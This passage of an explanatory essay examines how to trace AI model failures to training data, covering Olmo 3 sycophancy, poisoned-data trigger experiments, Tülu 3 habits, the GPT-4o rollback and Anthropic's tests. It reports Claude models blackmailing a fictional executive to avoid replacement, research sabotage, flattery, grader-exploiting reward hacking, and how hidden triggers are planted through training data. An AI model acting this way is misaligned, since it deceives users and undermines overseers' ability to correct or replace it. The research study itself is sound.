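| 50,000 pairs | 27.3% |
| 75,000 pairs | 31.1% |
| 100,000 pairs | 33.0% |
| Full preference data | 31.6% |

About 75,000 of these pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so Olmo 3's developers could have left out over 70% of the preference data without making the model less sycophantic. Even if all 60,000 filtered pairs had come from the Qwen half, 65,000 would have remained. A random sample of that size would probably produce a rate between 27% and 31%. The filter's failure therefore shows that the removed pairs did not account for most of the effect, but they may still have contributed to it.

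Reversing the labels on the Qwen pairs, by contrast, brought the rate down to 0.6%. Reversing them could reveal what filtering had missed because it changes every pair at once. Suppose each pair pushes the model very slightly towards giving in to objections. Removing some pairs leaves the others pushing in the same direction, and Olmo 3 had more pairs than the effect required. Reversing the labels reverses every push without anyone having to identify the worst pairs, and pushes too weak to detect in any single example can still add up.

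The mathematics of DPO suggests what the model learned from the contrast. If model *C* writes every chosen answer and model *R* every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

ln[*p_C*(*y*) / *p_R*(*y*)],

the logarithm of how much more likely *C* is than *R* to write answer *y*. Blank and colleagues approximate this for sycophancy with ln(*s_C* / *s_R*), where *s_C* and *s_R* are the rates at which the two models give in. Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%, so the value is about 3.1 with the original labels and −3.1 with the reversed ones. In 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of models, this value explained about three-quarters of the variation in sycophancy.

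The formula does not explain every result. When Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers, the rate was 29.8% with rejected answers from Qwen3-4B and 15.8% with rejected answers from Qwen3-14B. The formula predicts the opposite order, because Qwen3-14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B. Another difference between the chosen and rejected models, perhaps in general ability, may also have affected the result.

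Reversing labels, like other relabelling, adds a new training signal as well as removing the old one. The rate fell almost to zero, well below the roughly 12% seen before preference training, so the reversed pairs acted as corrective data and did more than cancel the effect of the original labels. That fall alone would not show what the original labels had done. The evidence is strong because Blank and colleagues trained the same checkpoint on each set of labels, and the rate rose with the original labels and fell with the reversed ones.

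The correction also had serious side effects. On a broad multiple-choice exam, the model trained on reversed labels scored 39%, compared with 58% for the one trained on the original labels. Some of the loss came from long answers that ran out of space before the model gave its choice. When the user's objection named a particular wrong answer, the model trained on reversed labels still switched 82% of the time, compared with 97.5% before preference training. It resisted objections that named no answer far better. The small Qwen model behaved similarly, switching after 0.6% of objections that named no answer but 59% of those that did.

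An experiment closer to real removal left out the Qwen pairs and trained only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. The rate was 21%, compared with 32% for the full data. Training on only the Qwen pairs gave a rate above 32%. Grouping the pairs by how their answers were produced was therefore more useful than ranking them one by one. Each of these runs used only about half as many pairs as the original, so a random half of the full data would still be a good comparison.

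When Blank and colleagues used SFT to train the model on only the chosen answers, sycophancy rose to 21%, an increase less than half as large as the one from preference training. The rest of that larger increase depended on contrasting the chosen answers with the rejected ones.

### Causes that work only together

Mackie developed his account of causes for cases in which several conditions are needed together. In his example, experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not sufficient, because the fire also required flammable material nearby and the absence of a suitably placed sprinkler. It was not necessary either, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house on fire. But the three conditions were sufficient together, and the other two would not have started a fire without the short circuit.

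This makes the short circuit an INUS condition, like the suspect data in World A: a needed part of one sufficient set of conditions among several. Mackie writes the general form as

(*A* and *X*) or *Y*,

where *A* is the short circuit, *X* is everything else that it needed, and *Y* is any other set of conditions that would also have started a fire. To say that *A* caused the fire usually implies that *A* and *X* were present and *Y* was not. In the barn, the cigarette belongs to *Y*, which is why it is awkward to say that the lightning caused the fire.

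The flammable material and the missing sprinkler are INUS conditions too, so removing the material or adding a sprinkler would also have prevented the fire. Mackie argues that which condition people pick out depends on the causal field, his term for the range of cases they are comparing. Exposure to radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier in his life, but it cannot explain why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, because all of them were exposed.

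### How clean data can complete a cause

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe training data that has little effect alone but a strong effect when they add harmless examples to it. The title refers to the false claim in homeopathy that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned small open models on requests to name a bird. When a request began with the name Michael, the training answer was one of 208 obsolete bird names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838), such as "Arctic Yager". They then asked the models unrelated questions, with and without the name Michael, and had another model judge whether the answers sounded like those of someone from the 19th century.

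Trained on 600 of these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave 19th-century answers to 8.1% of the questions that mentioned Michael. Clarke and colleagues then added 20,000 similar requests from James and Alice, answered with bird names that are still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9% but stayed low for other names. In a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the same addition raised the rate for Michael to 77.3%.

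Longer training does not seem to explain this. When every training set had 5,000 examples, the rate was highest for mixtures and at most 4.9% when all the examples were of one kind. The exact rates are less certain, because the judge was lenient. A person checked 220 answers that the judge had labelled as 19th-century in some of the Gemma runs, and agreed with only 55.5% of the labels.

The second experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues trained it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all wrongly labelled as 7, and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. They then put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the network labelled 9.8% of them as 7.

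They then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, and the rate rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the kind of clean data mattered. With or without the clean images, the network labelled almost every new 0 to 4 with the patch as 7, so the mislabelled images had already done some harm. Adding the clean images of 0 to 4 made this error spread to other digits.

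The network could fit the mislabelled images by learning either that digits from 0 to 4 count as 7 or that anything with the patch does. The clean images of 0 to 4 contradict the first rule, so they push the network towards the second, which also applies to a patched 8.

Clarke and colleagues express the same idea with ridge regression, a statistical method that fits data while penalising large coefficients. In the bird experiment, one feature is the task of naming a bird and the other is the name Michael. The two always occur together in the archaic examples, so these examples cannot be used to tell which feature goes with the 19th-century style. The researchers assume that the task is the larger feature and so needs a smaller coefficient. The penalty then favours linking the style to the task, and the style does not appear when Michael asks about something else. Once the data include James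 and Alice making the same request and receiving modern answers, the name becomes the better explanation.

The model predicts how much of the trait will appear when someone uses the name in an unrelated question:

*L* = 1 / [1 + *c*/*n*₁ + *c*/(*a* + *qn*₂)].

Here *n*₁ is the number of odd examples, *n*₂ is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the odd one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The values *a* and *c* set the strength of the penalty on the two features. Clarke and colleagues use *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration. With those values, 5,000 odd examples alone give an *L* of 0.03. Adding 5,000 clean examples of exactly the same task raises *L* to 0.63, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays at 0.03 however many there are. If there are no odd examples, *L* is 0.

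This agrees with the bird experiment, where general questions and answers had no effect when used instead of the modern bird names. But in another experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to speak German while it continued lists of numbers for Michael, then trained a fresh copy on the lists, which contained no German. For Gemma-3-4b-it, 15,000 of these lists alone had no effect, but adding enough clean lists made it answer Michael in German 98.7% of the time. With 200,000 of these lists and no clean ones, it answered him in German every time. Clarke and colleagues treat their formula as a simplified hypothesis, and it does not predict this last result.

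This result fits Mackie's general form better than the regression model. The 15,000 odd lists are *A*, the clean lists are part of *X*, and a much larger number of odd lists is one possible *Y*. The name is also part of *X*. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from all the examples, the German disappeared in all nine versions they tried, although the name Michael is not a plausible source of the model's German.

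A removal test on the bird data could therefore implicate either dataset. Removing the archaic names prevents the 19th-century answers, and so does removing the modern ones. Both datasets were necessary in this mix, so showing that one was necessary does not identify it as the cause. Most people would still blame the archaic names, with good reason, because only they have anything to do with the 19th century. But that judgment rests on what the examples contain and how the model probably learned from them, not on the removal test.

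Which data a developer calls the cause depends on the comparison, as Mackie describes. A developer who always trains on modern bird names will notice that adding the archaic names changes the model, and call them the cause. One who starts with the archaic names will see the change only after adding the modern names, and might blame those instead. Someone who tested the archaic dataset alone before adding it to a larger mix might judge it safe.

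The same pattern can occur with more worrying behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples in which an assistant exploits flaws in how a task is scored, under a system prompt that told it only to pass the grading script. When all the examples were exploits, 6.7% of the model's answers to other questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. With a training set of the same size in which only 20% of the examples were exploits and the rest were the model's own ordinary answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%. It was 6.0% when mathematics problems replaced those ordinary answers.

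These experiments used small models and data that the researchers designed, so they do not show how often clean data has this effect in commercial training. A single run may also miss the effect. With 500 odd lists among 100,000 clean ones, three runs of Qwen3-8B with the same settings had peak rates of German of 30%, 0% and 0%. A developer who compared only one run with the odd lists and one without them would probably have concluded that the lists made no difference.

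### Undoing a whole update

A company in a hurry may undo a whole group of changes at once, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it rolled back a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the system prompt late that Sunday, and began the rollback on Monday. If returning to the previous version ended the excessive flattery, something in the update was necessary to produce it.

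OpenAI gave two explanations. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29 according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of May 2 pointed to the combination of user ratings, memory changes and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. That is more like removing a safeguard, such as the sprinkler in Mackie's fire example, than directly causing the failure.

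The rollback fits either explanation. Suppose a model fails when its score is above 0, and the update raises the score from −2 to 1. Three changes might each have added 1, so undoing any one of them would have been enough. Or the new user ratings might have added 3 and the other changes nothing, so only removing the ratings would have helped. Rolling back returns the score to −2 in both cases.

OpenAI acknowledges that its release process had no specific test for sycophancy and that its trials with users did not measure it in enough detail. A single change could therefore have made the model much more sycophantic and still have looked like an improvement, especially if users liked the flattery. So the good results of each change by itself are not evidence that the changes caused the sycophancy in combination.

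The new system prompt had reduced some of the harm before the rollback began, so comparing what users saw before and after Monday does not measure the effect of the update alone. To measure that effect, OpenAI would have to compare both versions under the same system prompt. To separate the effects of the three changes it named, it would also have to train versions with only one or two of them. There are six such versions, and neither account mentions training any.

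## Running both tests on the same failure

A developer has to train versions of a model on different combinations of the data to learn what each part of the training mix contributed. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chunky Post-Training* for a small fault in Tülu 3. If a user asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model may answer that he did not invent it.

Tülu 3's fine-tuning mix has about 940,000 examples. Roughly 11,000 of them come from coconot, a dataset that teaches the model to push back, question a user's premise and generally be less sycophantic. About 250 coconot prompts are questions about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The training answer to that one is that he didn't. The developers wanted the model to learn to reject false claims, but rejecting every claim in this form fits the examples just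 as well, and data meant partly to reduce sycophancy seems to have given the model a new fault.

### Fewer rejections or more acceptances

Murray and colleagues trained versions of the model on different numbers of false claims about inventors, paired with answers that reject them, and true claims, paired with answers that accept them. They then measured how often each version rejected true claims. It did so less often when they cut the rejection examples, and also when they kept those and added acceptance examples. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so neither change removed much of the skill the examples were meant to teach.

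If they had added only acceptances, they could have concluded that these examples were enough to reduce the failure. But the new examples contained the right answers to the kind of question in the test, so they would probably have helped no matter what had made the model so contrary. The cause might have been the 250 rejections, the rest of coconot, or something in pretraining.

The removal runs added nothing to teach the model to accept true claims, yet it rejected them less often after training on fewer rejections. This is direct evidence that those rejections had caused part of the failure. A lack of examples of true claims cannot be the whole explanation, because the failure shrank while that shortage remained. The best description is that the model saw many rejections in one narrow form, with too few examples in the same form to balance them, and learned to reject claims in that form.

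The rest of coconot mattered too. Murray and colleagues varied the number of rejections again, with and without coconot in the remaining mix, and found that models rejected true claims at a lower background rate without it. They take this as a sign that the datasets interact. The effects could also simply add up, with coconot's other prompts raising the rate by the same amount however many questions about inventors the mix contains. The datasets would interact in the stricter sense if the inventor questions did more damage in a mix that already taught the model to contradict people. In either case, deleting only the 250 examples would have removed one cause and left another in place.

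### "I hope it is correct"

A second, simpler case involves a harmless pattern: Tülu 3 tends to end its solutions to math problems with "I hope it is correct". The pattern appears in over 100,000 training examples, and the phrase appears in 93% of answers to training prompts with two numbered parts. Murray and colleagues copied these examples, deleted the phrase from the copies, and trained models on many combinations of original and edited examples. How often a model used the phrase depended on the balance between the two. Models fine-tuned on data without the phrase never used it.

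All these models began from the same pretrained model. If pretraining had been enough to produce the habit, the phrase should have appeared at least occasionally in models that never saw it during fine-tuning. It is unlikely that the edited answers, which show the model how to finish without the phrase, trained out a habit it already had. The model would have to have learned from web text to end two-part problems with these exact words, and fine-tuning would have to have erased that habit completely, which is even less likely. Pretraining made the model able to write the sentence, but it wrote the sentence at the end of these problems because of the fine-tuning data.

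Murray and colleagues did not repeat Tülu 3's preference training and reinforcement learning for each version. In the released checkpoints, those later stages strengthened some accidental habits and weakened others, in no pattern the researchers could predict, though the habits generally survived. The direction of their results probably holds for the finished model, but the size of each effect may differ.

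### Six kinds of run

A full design adds control data, in case any extra training would have helped, and tries the suspect data on a clean model.

| Run | Training data | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The full mix | How often does the model fail? |
| Removed | The mix without the suspect data | Was the suspect data necessary? |
| Corrected | The full mix plus corrective data | Is the corrective data enough to stop the failure? |
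| Both | The mix without the suspect data, plus corrective data | What does the corrective data do when the suspect data is absent? |
| Control | The full mix plus control data | Would other added data have worked as well? |
| Planted | A clean model's mix plus the suspect data | Is the suspect data enough to produce the failure there? |

Adding the suspect data to a clean model with different training data tests whether the suspect data can cause the failure without the rest of the original mix. A model that behaves well after the suspect data is removed doesn't provide this test, because putting the data back only recreates the original mix.

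Bhalla and colleagues planted bad examples in otherwise normal SFT and preference data, and a small amount was enough to produce each unwanted trait. They could then judge every remedy by how closely it brought the model to the version trained without those examples. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned Olmo 3 only on coding problems, which did not make it more likely to refuse harmful requests. When they added the documents that their attribution methods had linked most strongly to refusal, the refusals appeared. They also found that removing such documents reduced refusals, and together the two results are good evidence that these documents contribute to refusal.

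The run with both changes helps to show what the corrective data acts on. If *f* is the failure rate in each run, the useful quantity is

(*f*_original − *f*_corrected) − (*f*_removed − *f*_both).

The first bracket is the improvement from the corrective data when the suspect data is present, and the second is the improvement when it is absent. If they are about equal, the corrective data helps as much without the suspect data as with it, so its success is little evidence about the suspect data. A large positive difference is harder to interpret. If removing the suspect data alone brings the failure rate close to zero, the corrective data has almost nothing left to improve, and the difference will be large however the corrective data works. A harder test, on which the model still sometimes fails after the removal, avoids this problem.

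Every run also needs tests of unrelated behaviour. One of Rosser and Lee's filtered models seemed to have stopped mentioning ethical frameworks, a habit they were trying to remove. But on every other behaviour it scored like the checkpoint before fine-tuning, so the training had probably failed to turn it into an assistant.

### Reading the results

In this table, "fails" means the model shows the failure about as often as in the original run, and "passes" means it rarely does.

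| Original | Removed | Corrected | Both | Control | Planted | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | The suspect data was necessary in this mix and is sufficient in the clean model |
| Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Redundant causes: the suspect data can teach the failure, but the rest of training is enough without it |
| Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Joint causes: the suspect data was necessary, but needs something that the clean model's training lacks |
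| Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Nothing implicates the suspect data, and the failure has a source elsewhere |
| Fails | Either | Passes | Passes | Passes | Either | Unspecific remedy: unrelated data works too, so the content of the corrective data explains little |
| Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails | The suspect data caused the failure, and the corrective data is too weak to offset it |
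| Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | The suspect data caused the failure, but the corrective data can also cause it |

The original run's result is the same in all of the first five rows, and so is the corrected run's. A developer who knows only that the repair worked therefore can't tell which of these rows applies, and in one of them the suspect data had nothing to do with the failure. Three more runs (removed, control and planted) are enough to tell the five rows apart. The run with both changes matters most when the repair has failed.

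Real results are rates, which seldom divide neatly into passes and fails. Here is the row for redundant causes with invented numbers, using the chatbot that agrees about the Great Wall. The suspect data is the set of ratings, and each figure is the share of false claims the chatbot accepts, averaged over three training runs.

| Run (all numbers invented) | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Original | 60% |
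| Ratings removed | 54% |
| Disagreement examples added | 8% |
| Ratings removed and disagreement examples added | 6% |
| Control data added | 57% |
| Clean model before adding the ratings | 4% |
| Clean model after adding the ratings | 52% |

The disagreement examples lower the rate by 52 points and the control data lowers it by 3, so about 49 points depend on what the examples contain. Without the ratings, the examples still lower the rate by 48 points. The difference in the formula is therefore only 4 points, so most of what the examples counteract is still present without the ratings.

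Adding the ratings to the clean model's training raises its rate by 48 points, so they can teach the habit. Removing them from the full mix lowers the rate by only 6 points, and that result alone could lead someone to underestimate their effect. Most likely, something else in the mix teaches the habit too. Suppose the developer suspects the fine-tuning conversations and trains two more versions. The rate is 55% without the conversations and 7% without either the conversations or the ratings. This would show that each source was enough to sustain the habit when the other was missing. If the rate had stayed near 50% with both removed, the developer would have to look for a third source, perhaps in pretraining.

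The conclusions also depend on how completely the developer removed the suspect data. Rosser and Lee tested their methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, which made the model give misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 examples at random lowered this rate to 13.9%. Removing 6,000 chosen by influence functions eliminated 71% of the bad advice but only lowered the rate to 12.2%. When a language model chose the examples, 97% of the bad advice was removed and the rate fell to zero. A developer who saw only the 12.2% result might well have thought that the financial advice was a minor cause.

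Removing data in larger groups can help. Removing the highest-ranked preference pairs reduced OLMo 2's compliance with dangerous requests by 63%, but Goodfire reduced it by 84% by removing the data from the four worst of the 20 models that had written the answers.

Comparing each result with random removal is still essential. In one test from *Follow the Gradient* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused 68.6% of harmless requests after training on Tülu 3's unfiltered data and 66.5% after targeted removal. Random removal lowered the rate further, to 63.8%, so the slight improvement from targeted removal can't be attributed to the filter.

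The sizes of the effects matter as well as their direction. In *Alignment Pretraining*, models tested before any post-training gave misaligned answers to 45% of one set of questions. Adding text about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining mix reduced this to 9%, while filtering out text about AI reduced it far less. When corrective data helps much more than removal, it must mostly be affecting something that removal leaves in place. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the related point that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to show it next.

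### What the full design costs

Running each of the six kinds of run with three random seeds takes 18 training runs, not counting any with random removal. The later training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took nine days. Repeating it once for each kind of run would take 54 days on the same hardware, which is longer than it took to train the base model. Very few companies would spend that long investigating why a chatbot is too agreeable about the Great Wall.

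Researchers make such experiments practical by scaling them down. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes 361 versions of a fine-tuned model. One was trained on correct data, and the other 360 cover every combination of six kinds of error, two positions for the error, three ways the reasoning or final answer could be wrong, and ten levels of corruption. The six kinds of run described above are a modest number by comparison.

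Even pretraining is affordable at a small enough scale. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of unsafe pictures from image generators, reports 21 pretraining runs, eight of which repeated two of the conditions with new random seeds. All 21 runs together took about 2,581 hours of processor time. At $2.50 an hour, the price Goodfire uses for the same kind of processor, they would cost about $6,500, or roughly $300 each.

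Rosser and Lee saved money differently. They used only 1% of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, about 25,000 examples, and trained a small set of added weights (LoRA) while leaving the original weights unchanged. Their model gave usable answers in the role of an assistant 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released model. If removing data has no effect on a stand-in this rough, the shortened training may be as much the reason as the data.

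Small models can still be a reasonable guide. Tülu 3 comes in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same SFT data. Murray and colleagues followed three accidental habits across the sizes and found substantial traces at every size, most consistently in the smallest. A developer could use a small model to decide which datasets to suspect, then reserve the expensive runs for those.

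Choosing which training examples to suspect costs comparatively little. Goodfire estimates that scoring every pair in a preference dataset of 378,000 pairs costs about $30 with its own method, $320 with a gradient-based method and $500 with a language model as judge. The $30 doesn't include the work of first building the probe that Goodfire's method uses.

### When retraining is impossible

A developer who cannot repeat pretraining can still run the full design on later stages by starting from a pretrained checkpoint. The conclusions then depend on that checkpoint. If removing the suspect SFT data stops the failure, that data was necessary for the failure in a model with this pretraining. If the failure persists, pretraining may be the cause, and there are ways to investigate that with little compute.

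Rosser and Lee started the reasoning of the pre-SFT Olmo 3 checkpoint with the word "Okay", which is how its reasoning often starts anyway. They also tried counting only the answers that were usable as an assistant's answers. For some behaviours, these adjustments closed the whole gap between the checkpoint and the fine-tuned model. The checkpoint apparently already had those behaviours, and SFT had mainly made the model act as an assistant more reliably, so removing SFT data was unlikely to get rid of them. Adding "Okay" did not increase refusal at all, and refusal was also the behaviour that responded to filtering.

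Researchers who have the training data but can't retrain the model can look for patterns in the data and then test them with prompts. Murray and colleagues use a language model to list ten features of every prompt and every answer in the training data. For a bad answer, their tool finds the 1,000 most similar answer features in the data and counts which prompt features occur with them. The tool linked Tülu 3's tendency to answer ornate questions with computer code to the formal vocabulary in coding datasets. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

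They also tested one such pattern by changing prompts. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, and 65% of answers use sympy, a piece of software that the finished model cannot run. Adding LaTeX to other problems, without changing their meaning, increased the model's use of sympy by 50% and lowered its accuracy, because the model often made up sympy's output. This shows that LaTeX triggers the habit. It is still an inference that the dataset taught the habit, but a good one, since LaTeX appears in only 0.07% of the prompts in the other mathematics datasets.

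Attribution scores and unlearning are meant to predict what retraining would do. Yu and colleagues explain that researchers often check scores by retraining on random subsets of the data, so an unchecked score is only a prediction. Luo and colleagues point to several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data in language models. *GUDA* uses unlearning to approximate an image generator trained without one group of pictures. In language models, however, the outcome of unlearning can depend on a model's training history, as described at the start, so it may not match the outcome of actually retraining without the data.

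Outsiders usually have far less to work with than Goodfire did. According to Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo and Tülu, Goodfire needed the preference data, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations, as well as a finished model, to trace a fault to preference training. The checkpoints also let Goodfire intervene without retraining. It took the average difference in internal activity between complying and refusing answers and added it to the SFT model. The model then began to comply with dangerous requests, but only when they came with formatting instructions. This intervention reproduced the failure but did not identify the data that caused it.

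Someone who has only the finished weights can still train some copies further on corrective data and others on control data, to see whether the fix depends on the corrective data. If they suspect that a particular kind of data caused the failure, they can also train a clean open model on it to see whether it could produce the failure. But they cannot find out whether the original model would have failed without that data.

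Chatting with a model can reveal a good deal about a failure but very little about its origin. Murray and colleagues, for example, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 2+5=7 in many wordings, 20 times each. It answered no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?", so it can evidently do the sum and is reacting to the phrasing. The failure resembles the case of Tülu 3 and the lightning rod, so a similar set of rejections may be the cause, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell without Claude's training data.

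A prompt that reduces a failure can mislead about its cause, just as added training data can. Murray and colleagues put example exchanges before their questions to Tülu 3 about real inventions. The model rejected fewer true claims after examples in which the assistant accepted true claims. Unrelated examples also had this effect, as did examples in which the assistant rejected false claims, which is the pattern behind the fault. They suspect that any preceding text moves the model away from the short, isolated questions on which it learned to say no. Anyone who had tried only the examples of good behaviour would naturally have concluded that the model was learning from them.

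## Did stories about evil AI cause Claude's blackmail?

In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude models blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to replace them. In May 2026 the company wrote on X that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". According to the fuller quotation in Futurism, it added that its later training had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. The research it published at the time gives fairly good evidence that much of the behaviour came from pretraining. The evidence that stories about evil AI were responsible is much weaker, because none of the experiments removed those stories.

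### The blackmail tests

Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an AI system that reads and sends email for a fictional company. In the best-known version, the system prompt instructed the model to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was abandoning that goal, that an executive called Kyle Johnson planned to have Alex replaced that afternoon, and that Johnson was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Johnson in 96% of runs. GPT-4.1 did so in 80% and Claude Haiku 3.5 in 10%, while Llama 4 Maverick never did with that prompt.

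The researchers had deliberately closed off other options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that nobody could reach the chief executive in time. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

When the emails contained neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals, the models did not misbehave, so what they had learned in training was not enough on its own to cause the misbehavior. Blackmail rates also varied widely across models, which suggests that reading about evil AI is not enough, since models from different companies have presumably read many of the same stories. But some of the models with low rates may have been less able to see how they could use the affair.

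### Why Anthropic blames pretraining

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) set out three hypotheses for the blackmail. The rewards in Claude's behavioural training might have encouraged it by mistake. Training for other abilities, such as coding, might have generalised badly. Or the safety training might not have covered some situations, leaving Claude to fall back on habits from pretraining. They now think these gaps are largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety data consisted of ordinary chats, while the blackmail tests had the model use tools and act without supervision.

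They give three reasons. Better safety data reduced the misbehaviour, and so did adding synthetic documents to change what the model had learned in pretraining. These improvements also lasted through reinforcement learning, during which even an untreated model improved.

The first two reasons rest on tests that added training data, and the added data would probably have worked under the other hypotheses too. For example, Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then repaired it by training it on a small amount of good health advice.

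The behaviour of the untreated model is more useful evidence. If the rewards had encouraged blackmail, more training on them should have made it more common. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for general readers, describes a scaled-down version of the later training on a smaller model, in which misaligned behaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. But this version concentrated on safety data, so it provides little evidence about whether training for coding or other abilities had generalised badly. Kutasov and colleagues say they normally test a suspected training environment by running the training with and without it, but they describe no such comparison for the ability training behind Claude 4.

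The baseline of a different experiment gives better evidence for their view. The team fine-tuned a base model on a small, generic set of transcripts, with no reinforcement learning, and the model blackmailed 65% of the time. This is close to a removal test, and it suggests that frequent blackmail did not require reinforcement learning. The result is not conclusive, because the transcripts came from a production reinforcement learning run and could have passed on habits learned there. Reinforcement learning might also have been able to teach blackmail to a model that had not already learned it. Still, a rate this high so early in training makes pretraining a much more likely source.

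The team also changed the AI system's name in a test where it could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the system was called Claude than when it had a random name, though it still misbehaved often. They infer that safety training had shaped the Claude character, and that under another name the model relied more on what it had learned about AI systems in pretraining. The result fits that explanation, but it could also come from a bad habit learned in later training that is stronger when the prompt does not mention Claude.

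### What each remedy achieved

The team called its test situations honeypots because each offers the model an unethical way to reach its goal. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations in which the assistant did not choose the unethical option. They then made the answers more thoughtful by adding instructions about ethics to the system prompt when generating them, and deleted those instructions before training.

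A third dataset, called "difficult advice", was quite different. It contained ordinary chats in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. Finally, the team trained base models on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave.

| Added data | Amount | Rate before | Rate after |
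|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, with the bait refused | About 30 million tokens | 22% | 15% |
| Honeypots, with ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | 22% | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | 22% | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million tokens | 22% | About 1% |
| Constitution documents and some stories | Over 300 million tokens | Over 60% | 25% |
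| Constitution documents with an emphasis on positive stories | Not given | 65% | 19% |

The first four rows show the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The last two rows show only the blackmail rate, in models that had not been through reinforcement learning, so they are not directly comparable with the first four.

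The 3% figure came from training on data that closely resembled the test, not on the advice data. The two are easy to confuse in Anthropic's shorter account, where the 3% is followed by the claim that the advice achieved "the same improvement" with 28 times less data. That claim compares the advice data with the 85-million-token set, which lowered the rate to about 1%.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate after training was 19%, barely below the original 22%. This control shows that extra chats about ethical dilemmas were not enough to repair the model.

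The team also tested the stories' effect separately. About 12,000 of them showed characters handling difficulties in a psychologically healthy way, for instance by setting boundaries or staying calm in hard conversations. Adding these stories to the documents reduced the rates of blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AI systems would have worked.

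Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 and the slightly earlier Sonnet 4.5 were both trained on situations much like the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on test-like situations. Sonnet 4.5's low rate is therefore at least partly the result of training that suppressed the symptom without removing its cause, a risk that Kutasov and colleagues describe.

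### What the advice data implies about the cause

The advice contained no tools, no threats to an AI system and no stories about AI, so Claude cannot have learned from it to recognise the test and must have applied something more general. Like the BERT model that needed only a few swapped sentences, Claude probably already had most of the relevant understanding and was not using it in these situations. The success of data so unlike the test does not show where the blackmail came from.

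This makes one version of the gap explanation less likely. If Claude had only lacked examples of good behaviour while acting alone, the honeypot refusals should have helped a great deal, because they were such examples. They lowered the rate by only seven points, while advice given in chats almost eliminated the behaviour. The team also added unused tools and more varied system prompts to its safety conversations during reinforcement learning, which produced a small but significant improvement. The gap seems to be more a lack of ethical reasoning in the training data than a lack of tools, although the absence of data that nobody had thought to include is a weak candidate for a cause.

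None of this shows where the blackmail came from. Training on good ethical advice could plausibly have offset faulty rewards, bad generalisation from coding or a habit from pretraining. Its success is therefore little evidence for any one of these causes over the others, and no evidence that a habit from pretraining came from stories about AI.

The positive stories seem more relevant, since they change what the model has read about AI systems. They show that such reading can affect whether a model blackmails, which makes the proposed cause more plausible. But they could also have counteracted a habit learned from other kinds of text. Pretraining data contains many accounts of people using secrets against each other, including employees about to lose their jobs. It also contains many thrillers, in which details like a hidden affair and a five o'clock deadline usually matter to the plot. A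 model could have learned from any of these to continue the emails with blackmail.

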